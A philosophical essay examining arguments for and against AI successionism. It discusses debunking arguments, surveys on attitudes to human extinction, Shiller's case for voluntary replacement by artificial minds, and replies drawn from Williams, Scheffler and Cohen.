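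Kahane says Benatar confuses the rest of the universe with the universe as a whole. Because we are part of the universe, we affect the whole even though we don't affect the rest. Kahane's best example is a fairly pleasant life that ends in a period of terrible suffering. The suffering has no effect on the earlier years, yet it makes a great difference to how well the life went. He also imagines that Max Brod had burned Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka had asked, and says Kafka would still have been an important writer. This is less convincing, because when people call a writer important they often mean influential. But the example of the suffering is enough to show that something can change the value of a whole without affecting its other parts.

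### A dilemma for the indifferent

A person can accept all this and still feel that humans are worth nothing from the standpoint of the universe. Either some things have value from that standpoint or nothing does.

If nothing matters, artificial successors have no value either, however intelligent they are, so nobody could prefer them on cosmic grounds. Mere indifference to replacement is easier to defend, because it doesn't involve preferring the successors. If nothing matters, replacement is no loss, but neither is torture or the destruction of the machines, and people who fight to keep humanity going are making no mistake. Nagel makes a similar point at the end of his essay when he says that if there is no reason to believe that anything matters, "then that doesn't matter either".

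Astronomers also could not have discovered that nothing has value. Kahane remarks that if the scientific picture of the world excludes value, it would exclude it even from a universe the size of a matchbox.

Few people who belittle humanity believe that nothing matters. In an essay published by the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), the philosopher Iskra Fileva observes that saying one thing matters less than we thought normally implies that something else matters more. Someone who tells a friend that possessions matter less than the friend thinks probably has family or health in mind. People who say that humans matter less than we believed therefore need to explain what matters more, and the stars are not a promising candidate.

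If some things do have value from the standpoint of the universe, the plausible candidates are happiness, love, understanding and the like, along with the beings capable of them. Copernicus worked out the motions of the planets and Shapley the distances of star clusters, but neither measured the value of these things. Darwin's work is more relevant, because if humans and other animals share ancestors, many animals probably feel pain much as we do. That adds to the number of beings who matter without making the others matter less. Humanity's successors might matter too if they had such capacities, but we would have to examine them to find out.

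Some people also treat the universe's indifference to us as a reason for us to be indifferent too. Kahane suggests in *Is the Universe Indifferent?* that complaints about cosmic indifference are fundamentally about a mismatch between the world and value. If he is right, anyone who complains that the universe is indifferent to suffering already believes that suffering is bad.

One can avoid the dilemma by denying that the universe has a standpoint and holding that things matter only to somebody. On that view, nobody can belittle human attachments by appealing to a cosmic standpoint, because there isn't one. The view also implies that the disappearance of everyone who can care about anything would be a very large event. Fileva (2023) ends by describing it as the point after which nothing will matter, possibly for eternity.

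### Someone who does lose a reason

The decentering argument works against one kind of person, someone who cares whether humanity survives only because he believes that God made the universe for it. If he reads Darwin and comes to think that nobody made the universe for anything, he loses his only reason to care, and it is fair to ask why he should go on caring. He cannot object that facts alone do not settle questions of value, because he already accepts the value premise that the argument needs, that only the purpose of creation has special worth.

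The philosopher James Rachels developed this kind of argument in *Created from Animals* (1990). As Dixon explains, Rachels thought that the traditional doctrine of human dignity had two main supports, the belief that God made man in his own image and the belief that humans alone are rational. He argued that Darwin's theory undermines both and makes it extremely difficult to find a third. Rachels claimed that the doctrine had lost its support, not that he had proved it false. This claim is more modest and harder to answer, because people should become less confident in a belief once they lose their grounds for it.

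How much this concession matters depends on how many people are like the man in the example. A believer can find out whether he is like that man by asking if losing his faith would make him stop minding his daughter's death. Most parents would still mind, which means they had other reasons all along. The concession also doesn't apply to people who still believe that God made the world for humanity, since natural selection does not contradict that belief.

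Rachels's second support, the claim that only humans can reason, is harder to defend now than when he wrote, because machines that prove famous theorems challenge it more directly than apes ever did. But people can still reason, and if that ability gave them worth when they thought nobody else on Earth had it, it can still do so. They do lose a reason to rank themselves above everything else. Rachels drew much the same lesson about animals, and mainly wanted people to treat animals better.

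Even someone who valued humanity only as the purpose of creation, and who no longer thinks creation has a purpose, has no grounds for welcoming successors. By his own standard, they would have to be that purpose. His old belief was not a secure basis for human continuity either. Grosseteste, for example, expected human births to stop once the Church was complete.

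## What a record of self-flattery would show

A defender of the decentering argument can give up the inference from humanity's place to its worth and argue instead that people are biased judges of their own importance. People have believed that the heavens turned for their benefit, that God had created them separately from the animals and that nothing else on Earth could do mathematics. Each belief flattered them, and each turned out to be false or lost its main support. The defender can say that we should therefore discount people's feeling that it matters whether humanity continues.

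This version of the argument is much stronger than the original. It requires only that humans overrate themselves, which could be true even if they are worth a great deal. It does not depend on Copernicus, because the archbishop of Pisa's claim that God had created all things for man would flatter humanity wherever the Earth was. It also requires no premise about what gives things worth. We could discover that humans are biased in their own favor without knowing their true worth, just as we can discover that a judge takes bribes without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

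But past errors count against a new belief only if the same habit of mind produced both. A man who has overrated his driving for thirty years may still be right that his death would be terrible for his children. The old beliefs were mostly about how the universe was arranged and where people came from, whereas this one is about what would be lost if people disappeared. The record is also mixed, because educated Europeans spent centuries calling the Earth the worst place in the universe. Danielson and Stoffel suspect that people who tell the dethronement story are flattering themselves too. To decide whether to discount the wish for human continuity, we have to look at what causes it.

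### How a debunking argument works

An argument that a belief deserves less trust because of how people came to hold it is called a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which in simpler words is:

1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. The process is "off track", meaning that it does not lead people towards the truth about such matters.
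3. So the belief is unjustified.

A belief chosen by tossing a coin, for example, is unjustified even if it happens to be true. Most off-track processes are less random. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

The first premise is hard to establish. According to one medical theory, Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, it is a reason to reject what Marx wrote only if the disease explains his belief so completely that his reasons played no part. The disease might only have drawn his attention to the subject, or he might have found good reasons later.

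Kahane thinks that the origins of a belief matter most when people have no more reasons to give for it and can only report that it seems right to them. People often reach that point when defending their concern for human continuity. When asked why it would be bad if there were no more people, many will give a few answers and then say that it just would be.

Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative". They can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false or that the opposite belief is justified. Both sides of a dispute may also have formed their beliefs through processes that don't track the truth, so he asks anyone who debunks an opponent's belief to check first that no such process produced their own.

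### What a bias does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why debunking is only negative. Suppose a woman begins with a probability of 0.5 that human continuity matters for its own sake, apart from the suffering that a violent extinction would cause. Her evidence is that she has a strong intuition that it does. Let *a* be the probability that she would have this intuition if continuity matters, and *b* the probability that she would have it if continuity doesn't. Since she began at 0.5, her new probability should be

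*a* / (*a* + *b*).

| | Intuition appears if continuity matters (*a*) | Intuition appears if it doesn't (*b*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Strong bias | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Intuition worthless as evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The intuition is good evidence if she has little bias. If her bias is strong, she would probably have felt the same even if continuity didn't matter, so the intuition barely raises her probability that it does. If she would have been equally likely to feel it either way, her probability shouldn't change.

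Her probability doesn't fall below 0.5 in any of these cases. A smoke alarm that sounds nine nights in ten whether or not there is a fire is useless, but that doesn't suggest the house is safe. The intuition would lower her probability only if it were more common when continuity didn't matter than when it did. Self-flattery wouldn't have that effect, because people who flatter themselves do so whether or not they deserve it.

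The bias can therefore remove support for human continuity, but it doesn't support indifference. A defender may rightly object that starting at 0.5 is arbitrary. Someone who starts at 0.2 and finds the intuition worthless will stay at 0.2, but their doubt came from something other than the bias and needs its own defence. Even at 0.5, indifference would be a gamble, as it is for someone who relies on other inhabited worlds.

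### Natural selection and the wish to survive

One possible source of the bias is evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that saw an action's danger as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to do harm, would run off cliffs or attack its own young, and so leave few descendants. People in very different cultures agree that survival is worth promoting and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of these tendencies. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

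She uses this history against realists, who hold that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. She argues that if natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, most of our values are probably mistaken. Realists could reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp that truth, but she thinks this is bad science.

Some philosophers defend the second option. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to it are flawed. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. A full explanation of why competent mathematicians believe what they do has to mention that they sometimes see what is true, and the same may hold for moral beliefs. The comparison helps only if there are moral truths to see, which is part of what Street and the realists disagree about.

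A successionist who wants to dismiss the wish for human survival as an evolved prejudice needs the first option, but that option would also undermine the beliefs that happiness is good, that knowledge is worth having and that suffering is bad. Kahane's main objection to evolutionary debunking is that philosophers use it against a few values they dislike, although the same reasoning threatens the rest. Faggella hopes that AI will carry consciousness on to greater bliss, so he would have to explain why evolution misled people about human survival but not about bliss.

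Street avoids her own dilemma by giving up realism. On one view of the kind she prefers, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person would value after careful reflection. There is then no independent truth about value that natural selection could have led us away from, and a wish for human continuity is justified if it survives reflection. Kahane similarly argues that evolutionary debunking presupposes an objective truth about value, and that many people who make such arguments overlook this.

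Evolution also explains some attachments better than others. It is easy to see how caring for one's children helped people leave descendants, but much harder to see how caring whether there will be people in ten thousand years could have done so. That concern may have grown out of feelings for one's family, but reflection must have helped extend it that far into the future.

### Jaquet on the belief that humans matter more

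In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, François Jaquet (2019) avoids the problem of debunking everything by targeting only the belief that human interests count for more than the similar interests of other animals. He attributes this belief largely to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most people who eat meat also think it wrong to hurt animals needlessly. They can relieve the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals matter less.

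Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online experiments. Participants first reported how much meat they ate. In one experiment, some then read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and the others read about its health benefits. Everyone rated statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals" on a six-point scale. In all three experiments, meat-eaters reminded of the harm to animals agreed more strongly with statements that put humans first.

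These experiments show that dissonance can strengthen the belief, but not that it is the main cause, because participants who read the other texts also tended to put humans first. Jaquet replies that they ate meat too, so they already had some dissonance to relieve. He adds that the 81 vegetarian participants mostly rejected the belief. But people who think animals matter as much as humans are more likely to become vegetarians.

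His best answer to this comes from another study, in which researchers told people how intelligent tapirs or pigs were. This changed their views of the moral standing of tapirs but not of pigs, which suggests that people ignore such facts when they want to go on eating an animal. But nobody needs to believe that human continuity matters in order to justify eating meat, so this explanation doesn't extend to that belief.

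Jaquet's other explanation might give us reason to distrust the belief. *Speciesism and Tribalism* (Jaquet, 2021) traces it to an evolved tendency to favour one's own group. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided people into two groups, told them that the division was random, and asked them to allocate money to other participants. They cared more about putting their own group ahead than about getting it as much money as possible. Jaquet argues that the same tendency produces racist beliefs, so a moral belief that depends on it deserves little trust.

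People may well treat machines as another outgroup, which is a good reason to be suspicious if they dismiss a machine's possible suffering without looking into it. But tribalism poorly explains the belief that human extinction would be bad. People also think it would be bad if an asteroid killed everyone, and in that case there is no rival group.

Jaquet concedes that debunking a claim gives no reason to disbelieve it, but adds that debunking can settle a conflict between two intuitions by removing one. In his case, the remaining intuition is that merely biological differences don't matter. Applied to AI, this implies that a machine with a mind like ours would matter as much as we do. It doesn't imply that losing humans would be no loss, just as the equal worth of two children doesn't make it acceptable to lose one.

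He also suggests subtracting from a person's confidence whatever the defective processes contributed. If *C*₁ is the person's actual confidence, *C*₂ the part due to dissonance and *C*₃ the part due to tribalism, the justified confidence is at most

*C*₁ − (*C*₂ + *C*₃).

Jaquet expects the result to be below 0.5, but this method may subtract the same confidence twice. Suppose a man is 0.9 confident that humans matter more, and would be only 0.5 confident if either influence were missing. Each influence then seems to contribute 0.4, and subtracting both leaves 0.1. Read as a probability, that would make him 90% sure that humans do *not* matter more, although he has learned only that his intuition was unreliable. Under Bayes' rule, learning that the intuition is worthless only returns him to the probability he would have had without it, however many biases produced it.

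### How people judge human extinction

If people greatly overrate their own species, one would expect them to find its extinction uniquely terrible. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 Americans, 78% of whom said that human extinction would be bad. The researchers then used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out how bad people thought it would be.

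Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

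Other participants, assigned at random, answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the last added that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

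| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, only about one in five people in the two general samples found human extinction uniquely bad. But among people who had made preventing extinction their most important cause, 24 out of 28 did.

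The most telling result is that more people found extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans. A general tendency to flatter the human species should have had the opposite effect. Schubert and colleagues explain that people feel so strongly for human victims that they focus on the deaths, and that they think more about the survival of the species when the victims move them less. People evidently care more about humans than about zebras, as Jaquet would expect, but they care about humans as individuals.

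People who judged that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference may still have thought extinction a terrible loss. The version with the very good future also gave participants a strong hint by stating that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. None of the versions mentioned successors, so the answers do not show what people would think of replacement.

In both general samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that concern for humanity's future is a reflex that disappears when people think. It also suggests that the concern might survive the kind of reflection that matters on views like Street's.

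Later surveys also found that most people think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two groups of Americans and one group of Chinese participants. In each group, between 66% and 70% said extinction would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. These surveys did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying, so they do not confirm the more surprising result.

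The priority Americans give to reducing the risk of extinction evidently depends a good deal on how they are asked. When they ranked eight problems for society to work on, reducing that risk came sixth on average, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. In a separate survey that asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority.

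Surveys cannot measure *b* in the calculation, which is how often people would feel that continuity matters if it didn't. Continuity either matters for everyone surveyed or for none of them, so researchers cannot compare people for whom it matters with people for whom it doesn't. If people would be equally likely to have an intuition whether or not it was true, it is worthless as evidence, whether 70% or 90% of them would have it. But anyone who claims that people greatly exaggerate the importance of their species has to explain why so few of them do so when asked.

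### Why replacement might appeal to people who build AI

People who feel no attachment to human continuity can also have motives unrelated to whether their view is true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread among people who build AI. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread or die out, roughly as genes do, when people copy and alter them.

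Kulveit begins with the same discomfort that Jaquet finds in meat-eaters. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could escape human control. They keep working on it, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Sadness about becoming obsolete and fear of a catastrophe add to the strain. So do the desire to be on the winning side and a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

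An idea that relieves this strain can spread whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it very well because it lets AI builders think that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are only apes, that favouring them resembles racism, or that AIs are our children. The decentering argument would serve the same purpose, since people who think human continuity never mattered need not worry about putting it at risk. Kulveit grants that most builders comfort themselves with less drastic ideas, such as that it is better for the good guys to develop powerful AI first.

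The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no experiment to support it. Researchers could adapt Jaquet and Cova's experiment by reminding some AI developers of the dangers of their work and seeing whether they became more favourable to replacement than colleagues who had read something else. One commenter on the essay thought most successionists trust in progress too firmly ever to feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes. De Garis also fits the account poorly, because he went on fearing extermination while he worked on an artificial brain.

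In a comment on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is "bad form to psychologize one's political opponents" before answering their arguments. He wanted Kulveit to explain in neutral terms how systems of ideas spread, then refute successionism, and only then explain its appeal. He also pointed out that someone could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement. Another reader suggested, as an example, that people may worry about an AI catastrophe because they enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. If such explanations were enough to discredit a view, they would discredit most views.

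Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about ideas of AI doom and accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one. He had also said at the start of the essay that he was setting aside whether successionism is true, although he later calls it "false and dangerous" and lists some objections in an appendix.

Ngo is right about the order, and Kahane's first premise shows why. The premise requires that a person's reasons played no real part in producing the belief, and nobody can judge that without examining the reasons. A successionist who argues that artificial minds could have better lives than ours has given a reason, and we can't judge whether it is a good one by knowing who pays his salary.

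Bayes' rule applies equally to both sides. With little bias (0.9 and 0.2), a person who starts with a 0.5 credence that continuity matters and finds that he *lacks* the intuition should lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. But if his work would have dulled the intuition equally often whether or not continuity matters, its absence is not evidence either way, and he should stay at 0.5. So if Kulveit is right about the builders and the defender of the decentering argument is right about everyone else, neither side can rely on its feelings.

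Someone whom both biases leave at 0.5 still has a reason to keep humanity going. Kulveit notes in his appendix that we understand consciousness and value poorly, so replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things whose worth we have not yet grasped. If we preserve humanity, we can still change our minds later. One commenter answered that pausing AI development until we settle these questions would leave us exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. That is a fair point about the risks of waiting, but it concerns how best to survive, and the commenter also hoped that humanity would be preserved.

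## Whether caring about human continuity is parochial

A preference can be unfair even if nobody is deceived about it, as when a judge openly favours her nephew. The charge of parochialism is mainly a charge of unfairness, so someone can face it even after correcting every bias in their thinking. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly made this charge against Elon Musk at a party in the Napa Valley in July 2015.

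The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, gives an eyewitness account of an argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist" for looking down on some forms of life merely because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

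Musk told the story again on 28 April 2026, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he had helped to found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Tegmark's account of the evening does not include that answer. Musk also had a motive to present OpenAI's founding as a defence of humanity, since he was accusing the company of betraying its mission. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish what Page said.

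The two versions contain different accusations. One is that Musk looked down on minds because of the material they run on, which is a recognisable fault. The other is that he objected to the death of every human being, which he could have done even if he thought silicon minds were as good as human ones.

### Singer's argument and whom it protects

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in arguments about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's principle is that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. If a horse and a child are in equally bad pain, there is equal reason to relieve each one's pain. The principle does not require equal treatment when interests differ. A pig has no interest in voting, and a slap that would hurt a baby may hardly bother a horse.

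Singer defends the principle by asking what could justify counting human pain for more. If the answer is reason or language, newborn babies have less of either than some adult animals do, and people don't think a baby's pain counts for less. If the answer is that the baby is human, Singer replies that this is much like a racist counting white people's pain for more because they are white.

A being must be able to feel something to have interests. A boy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't harm its interests, because it has none. Singer's principle therefore covers a machine only if the machine has experiences. For anyone who accuses others of speciesism in Singer's sense, the most important question is whether machines would necessarily be conscious. According to Tegmark, Page called that question a red herring.

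If some machines have experiences, their pain and ours count equally. People want to stay alive, to finish what they have started and to see their children grow up, and these interests keep their full weight however many clever machines there are. Singer also gives most humans extra protection. In a passage that Bernard Williams quotes in *The Human Prejudice*, Singer and Helga Kuhse explain why killing a human is usually more serious than killing another animal. They cite self-awareness, rationality, a moral sense and autonomy, all of which most adults have.

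The principle does not settle how to treat beings who do not exist yet. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer distinguishes a "total" view, on which adding happy beings makes the world better, from a "prior existence" view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. A person can hold either view and still give equal weight to equal interests. Singer's principle therefore supports replacement only with a further argument that we ought to create happier beings and make room for them.

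### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), supplies that argument without mentioning Copernicus or Darwin. In simpler words, it runs:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
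3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if it changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures could turn them into well-being more efficiently than humans do.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once we can build such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

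Shiller assumes the two claims about technology and defends the third premise with the non-identity problem. A country that burns coal for another century will affect who meets whom and when they have children. The people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would not have existed if the country had stopped, so the coal has not made them worse off. Most people still think burning it would be wrong. Shiller infers that we must care how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be.

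He then argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, we should also choose a much better future when it requires only a small sacrifice. Shiller says this holds even if lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because when our choice decides who will exist, there are no particular people whose well-being we could raise or lower. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one.

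Shiller proposes a gentle replacement, without force or suicide. Each generation would have fewer human children until none were born, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and says only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

He also answers three objections. Some people think our imperfections give life its depth, and he replies that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of imperfection, including gambling problems if these helped. Others would rather use medicine to perfect human beings. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier, and notes that perfected humans would still need a great deal of farmland. To those who value diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and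 that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

In a footnote, Shiller adds that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures too. Some readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is false, and Shiller says that sceptics may read the whole argument the same way.

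### Consent, doubt and irreversibility

Shiller's ban on force makes extinction very hard to achieve, because everybody would have to agree to stop having human children. If 99% of people chose artificial children and the other 1% kept replacing themselves, about 80 million humans would remain, and they could continue indefinitely. Shiller could tell them that they were not being decent, but he accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice to them.

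It is also unclear why the artificial creatures would need all of the Earth's land. In answering the objection about diversity, Shiller suggests that a large artificial population could live on some of the Earth's resources while the rest returned to nature. Some of the land left for forests could then be left for people instead. He could reply that artificial creatures would do more good with every acre, but then he would have to clear the forests as well, as his footnote suggests.

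Doubt about machine consciousness is a weaker objection to replacing humans than it first appears. Suppose a century of human life is worth 1 unit, and a century of artificial life is worth 10 if the creatures are conscious and nothing if they are not. If the two possibilities are equally likely, replacement has an expected value of 5 units per century, compared with 1 for keeping humans. Someone who goes by expected value would choose replacement if the chance of consciousness were above one in ten.

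But extinction is irreversible, and this changes the calculation. Suppose that people could wait a century, find out whether the machines are conscious, and then decide. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, people would keep the human world and its 1 unit per century. The average for every later century would then be (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. Over a future of *N* centuries, the expected values are

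replacing now: 5*N*

waiting a century: 1 + 5.5(*N* − 1).

Waiting is better if the future lasts more than nine centuries. Over a hundred centuries, it yields 545.5 units, compared with 500 for not waiting. The numbers are invented, but they show that even someone who cares only about total well-being, and expects a great deal from machines, can have a strong reason not to hurry. That reason holds only if research can settle the question. Shiller calls it a very reasonable view that we could never find out. In that case waiting would gain nothing, and on these figures it would lose 4 units.

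### Whether better lives elsewhere oblige anyone to give way

The harder question is what humans would owe if it were certain that the machines were conscious and happier. Shiller's third premise resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. But parents who follow Savulescu's principle still have a child of their own, whereas Shiller asks all humans to stop having children so that machines can have the resources.

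Suppose the people of one valley lead much happier lives than those of the next, and use their land better. By Shiller's reasoning, the decent thing for the less happy valley would be to stop having children and leave its fields to the neighbours. Hardly anyone would accept that. Shiller can answer that the sacrifice would be too great, because the valley's people want their community to go on. But people also want humanity to go on, so that wish counts in both cases. He can also say that machines would be happier than humans by a much wider margin. That would make the sacrifice do more good, but it is not obvious that it would make it a duty rather than an act of generosity.

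The same reasoning would also imply that the successors should be replaced as soon as somebody designed a better model.

Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, reject Shiller's conclusion for a different reason. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Beings who never exist have no complaint, so we wrong no artificial creatures by not building them. This reasoning gives little support to defenders of human continuity, because it also implies that we wrong no unborn humans by not having them.

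### Williams and the human prejudice

All these tests compare one kind of life with another from a neutral standpoint. Bernard Williams denied that people need to justify their attachment to humanity from such a standpoint. He argued that Renaissance writers, who thought man was the finest thing in creation, and Luther, who thought man was hideously fallen, both assumed that humanity mattered on a cosmic scale. People who say that humanity has only a vanishingly small importance in the universe still assume that there is such a scale, and place humanity very low on it. Williams thought they were confusing failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test.

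If Williams is right, de Garis had no cosmic standpoint from which to call human preoccupations pathetic. Kahane would disagree, since he thinks we can sensibly ask how much we matter in the universe as a whole. On Williams's view, people who favour human beings can say that humans matter more to us without claiming that they matter more in absolute terms. In Vox, Samuel takes the same line against the successionists, writing that value is "always value to someone".

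Singer's comparison with racism is still a challenge, because humans matter more "to us" in much the way that white people matter more to white racists. Williams answers that racists who had to justify themselves made false and self-serving claims that black people were less intelligent or less moral. But when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without relying on any theory about human language or culture. Williams adds that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas this is the only question there can be with other animals, because they cannot argue back.

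Williams also asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. One answer is that a world with self-aware beings is simply better, but Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic scale of importance. Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering equally. Williams replies that anyone who really felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer objects that such an observer would feel all the happiness too. This seems fair, since few utilitarians care only about suffering.

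Williams ends by imagining visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some people collaborate on principle, while others resist under the slogan "Stand up for human beings", appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks this loyalty is already one of our ethical ideas, but we seldom need to put it into words because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

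He then supposes that the visitors conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators who have renounced every merely human attachment might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

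One objection is that people have asked the same question in ethnic wars. Savulescu, among others, thinks Williams underestimates how closely loyalty to a species resembles racism. Williams concedes that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism are often right about how people treat animals. Loyalty therefore needs limits based on something other than loyalty. A plausible limit is that loyalty can justify protecting our own but not abusing outsiders. Humans could then refuse to disappear for the visitors' sake, but could not torment conscious machines to make human life more comfortable.

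Artificial descendants could not satisfy someone whose loyalty is to *Homo sapiens*. But a machine that could give and understand reasons would be more like the visitors than like a horse, and it would be a mistake to ask only how we should treat it. People who lived alongside such machines for long enough might come to think of them as "one of us", but that would not give humans a reason to accept being replaced.

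### Scheffler on the need for later people

Samuel Scheffler asks how people would live if they knew that nobody would come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he supposes that you will live to a normal age, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Your own life is no shorter in either case. Scheffler still expects many people to lose heart, beginning with those whose work is meant for the future, such as a cancer researcher who hopes for a cure in fifty years.

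He concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of humanity. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he explains that the imminent end of the human race would do more than our own deaths to stop us from treating other things as important. He does not deny that many people are terrified of dying.

The infertile world closely resembles Shiller's proposal, in which nobody dies early and each generation is smaller than the last. If Scheffler is right, the last generations could lose much of what makes their lives worth living. Shiller's argument would then fail by its own standard, which requires that replacement do little harm.

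Scheffler's claim is an untested prediction about how people would feel, though. Some people would probably go on enjoying music and friendship, much as people in a hospice do. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, raised a deeper problem by asking whether Scheffler makes life a Ponzi scheme, which pays each set of investors with the next set's money. Humanity will end eventually. If the value of each generation's activities depended on the value of the next generation's, the last generation's activities would have no value, and neither would those of any earlier generation, including ours.

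Scheffler can avoid this result by saying that only part of what we value depends on later people. A cure for cancer is worth having because it helps patients, even if their great-grandchildren are the last people on Earth. But then the last generation could also have much that is worthwhile, and the loss from Shiller's plan would be smaller than it first seemed.

Artificial descendants could take the place of human ones for some people. A mathematician might be content for conscious machines to use her theorems, and a Welsh poet might be glad of any reader who understood Welsh and felt something. But machines would have no use for a cancer researcher's work, because they do not get cancer, and they would not console people who mainly wanted grandchildren. If the machines felt nothing, the poet would have no readers, even if the machines preserved the poems.

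### Cohen and Frick on keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) disputes a different part of Shiller's case, the assumption that it is always worth exchanging a thing for a better one. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. A museum director who would swap any statue for a slightly finer one values the beauty in the statues rather than the statues themselves.

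The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* distinguishes three grounds for this bias. We may value a thing for its relationship to particular people, as a widow values her husband's watch. We may value it as the particular thing it is. We may also think we should accept some things as we find them instead of shaping everything to our wishes. The bias is not absolute, so Cohen's view allows burning a statue to keep a child from freezing.

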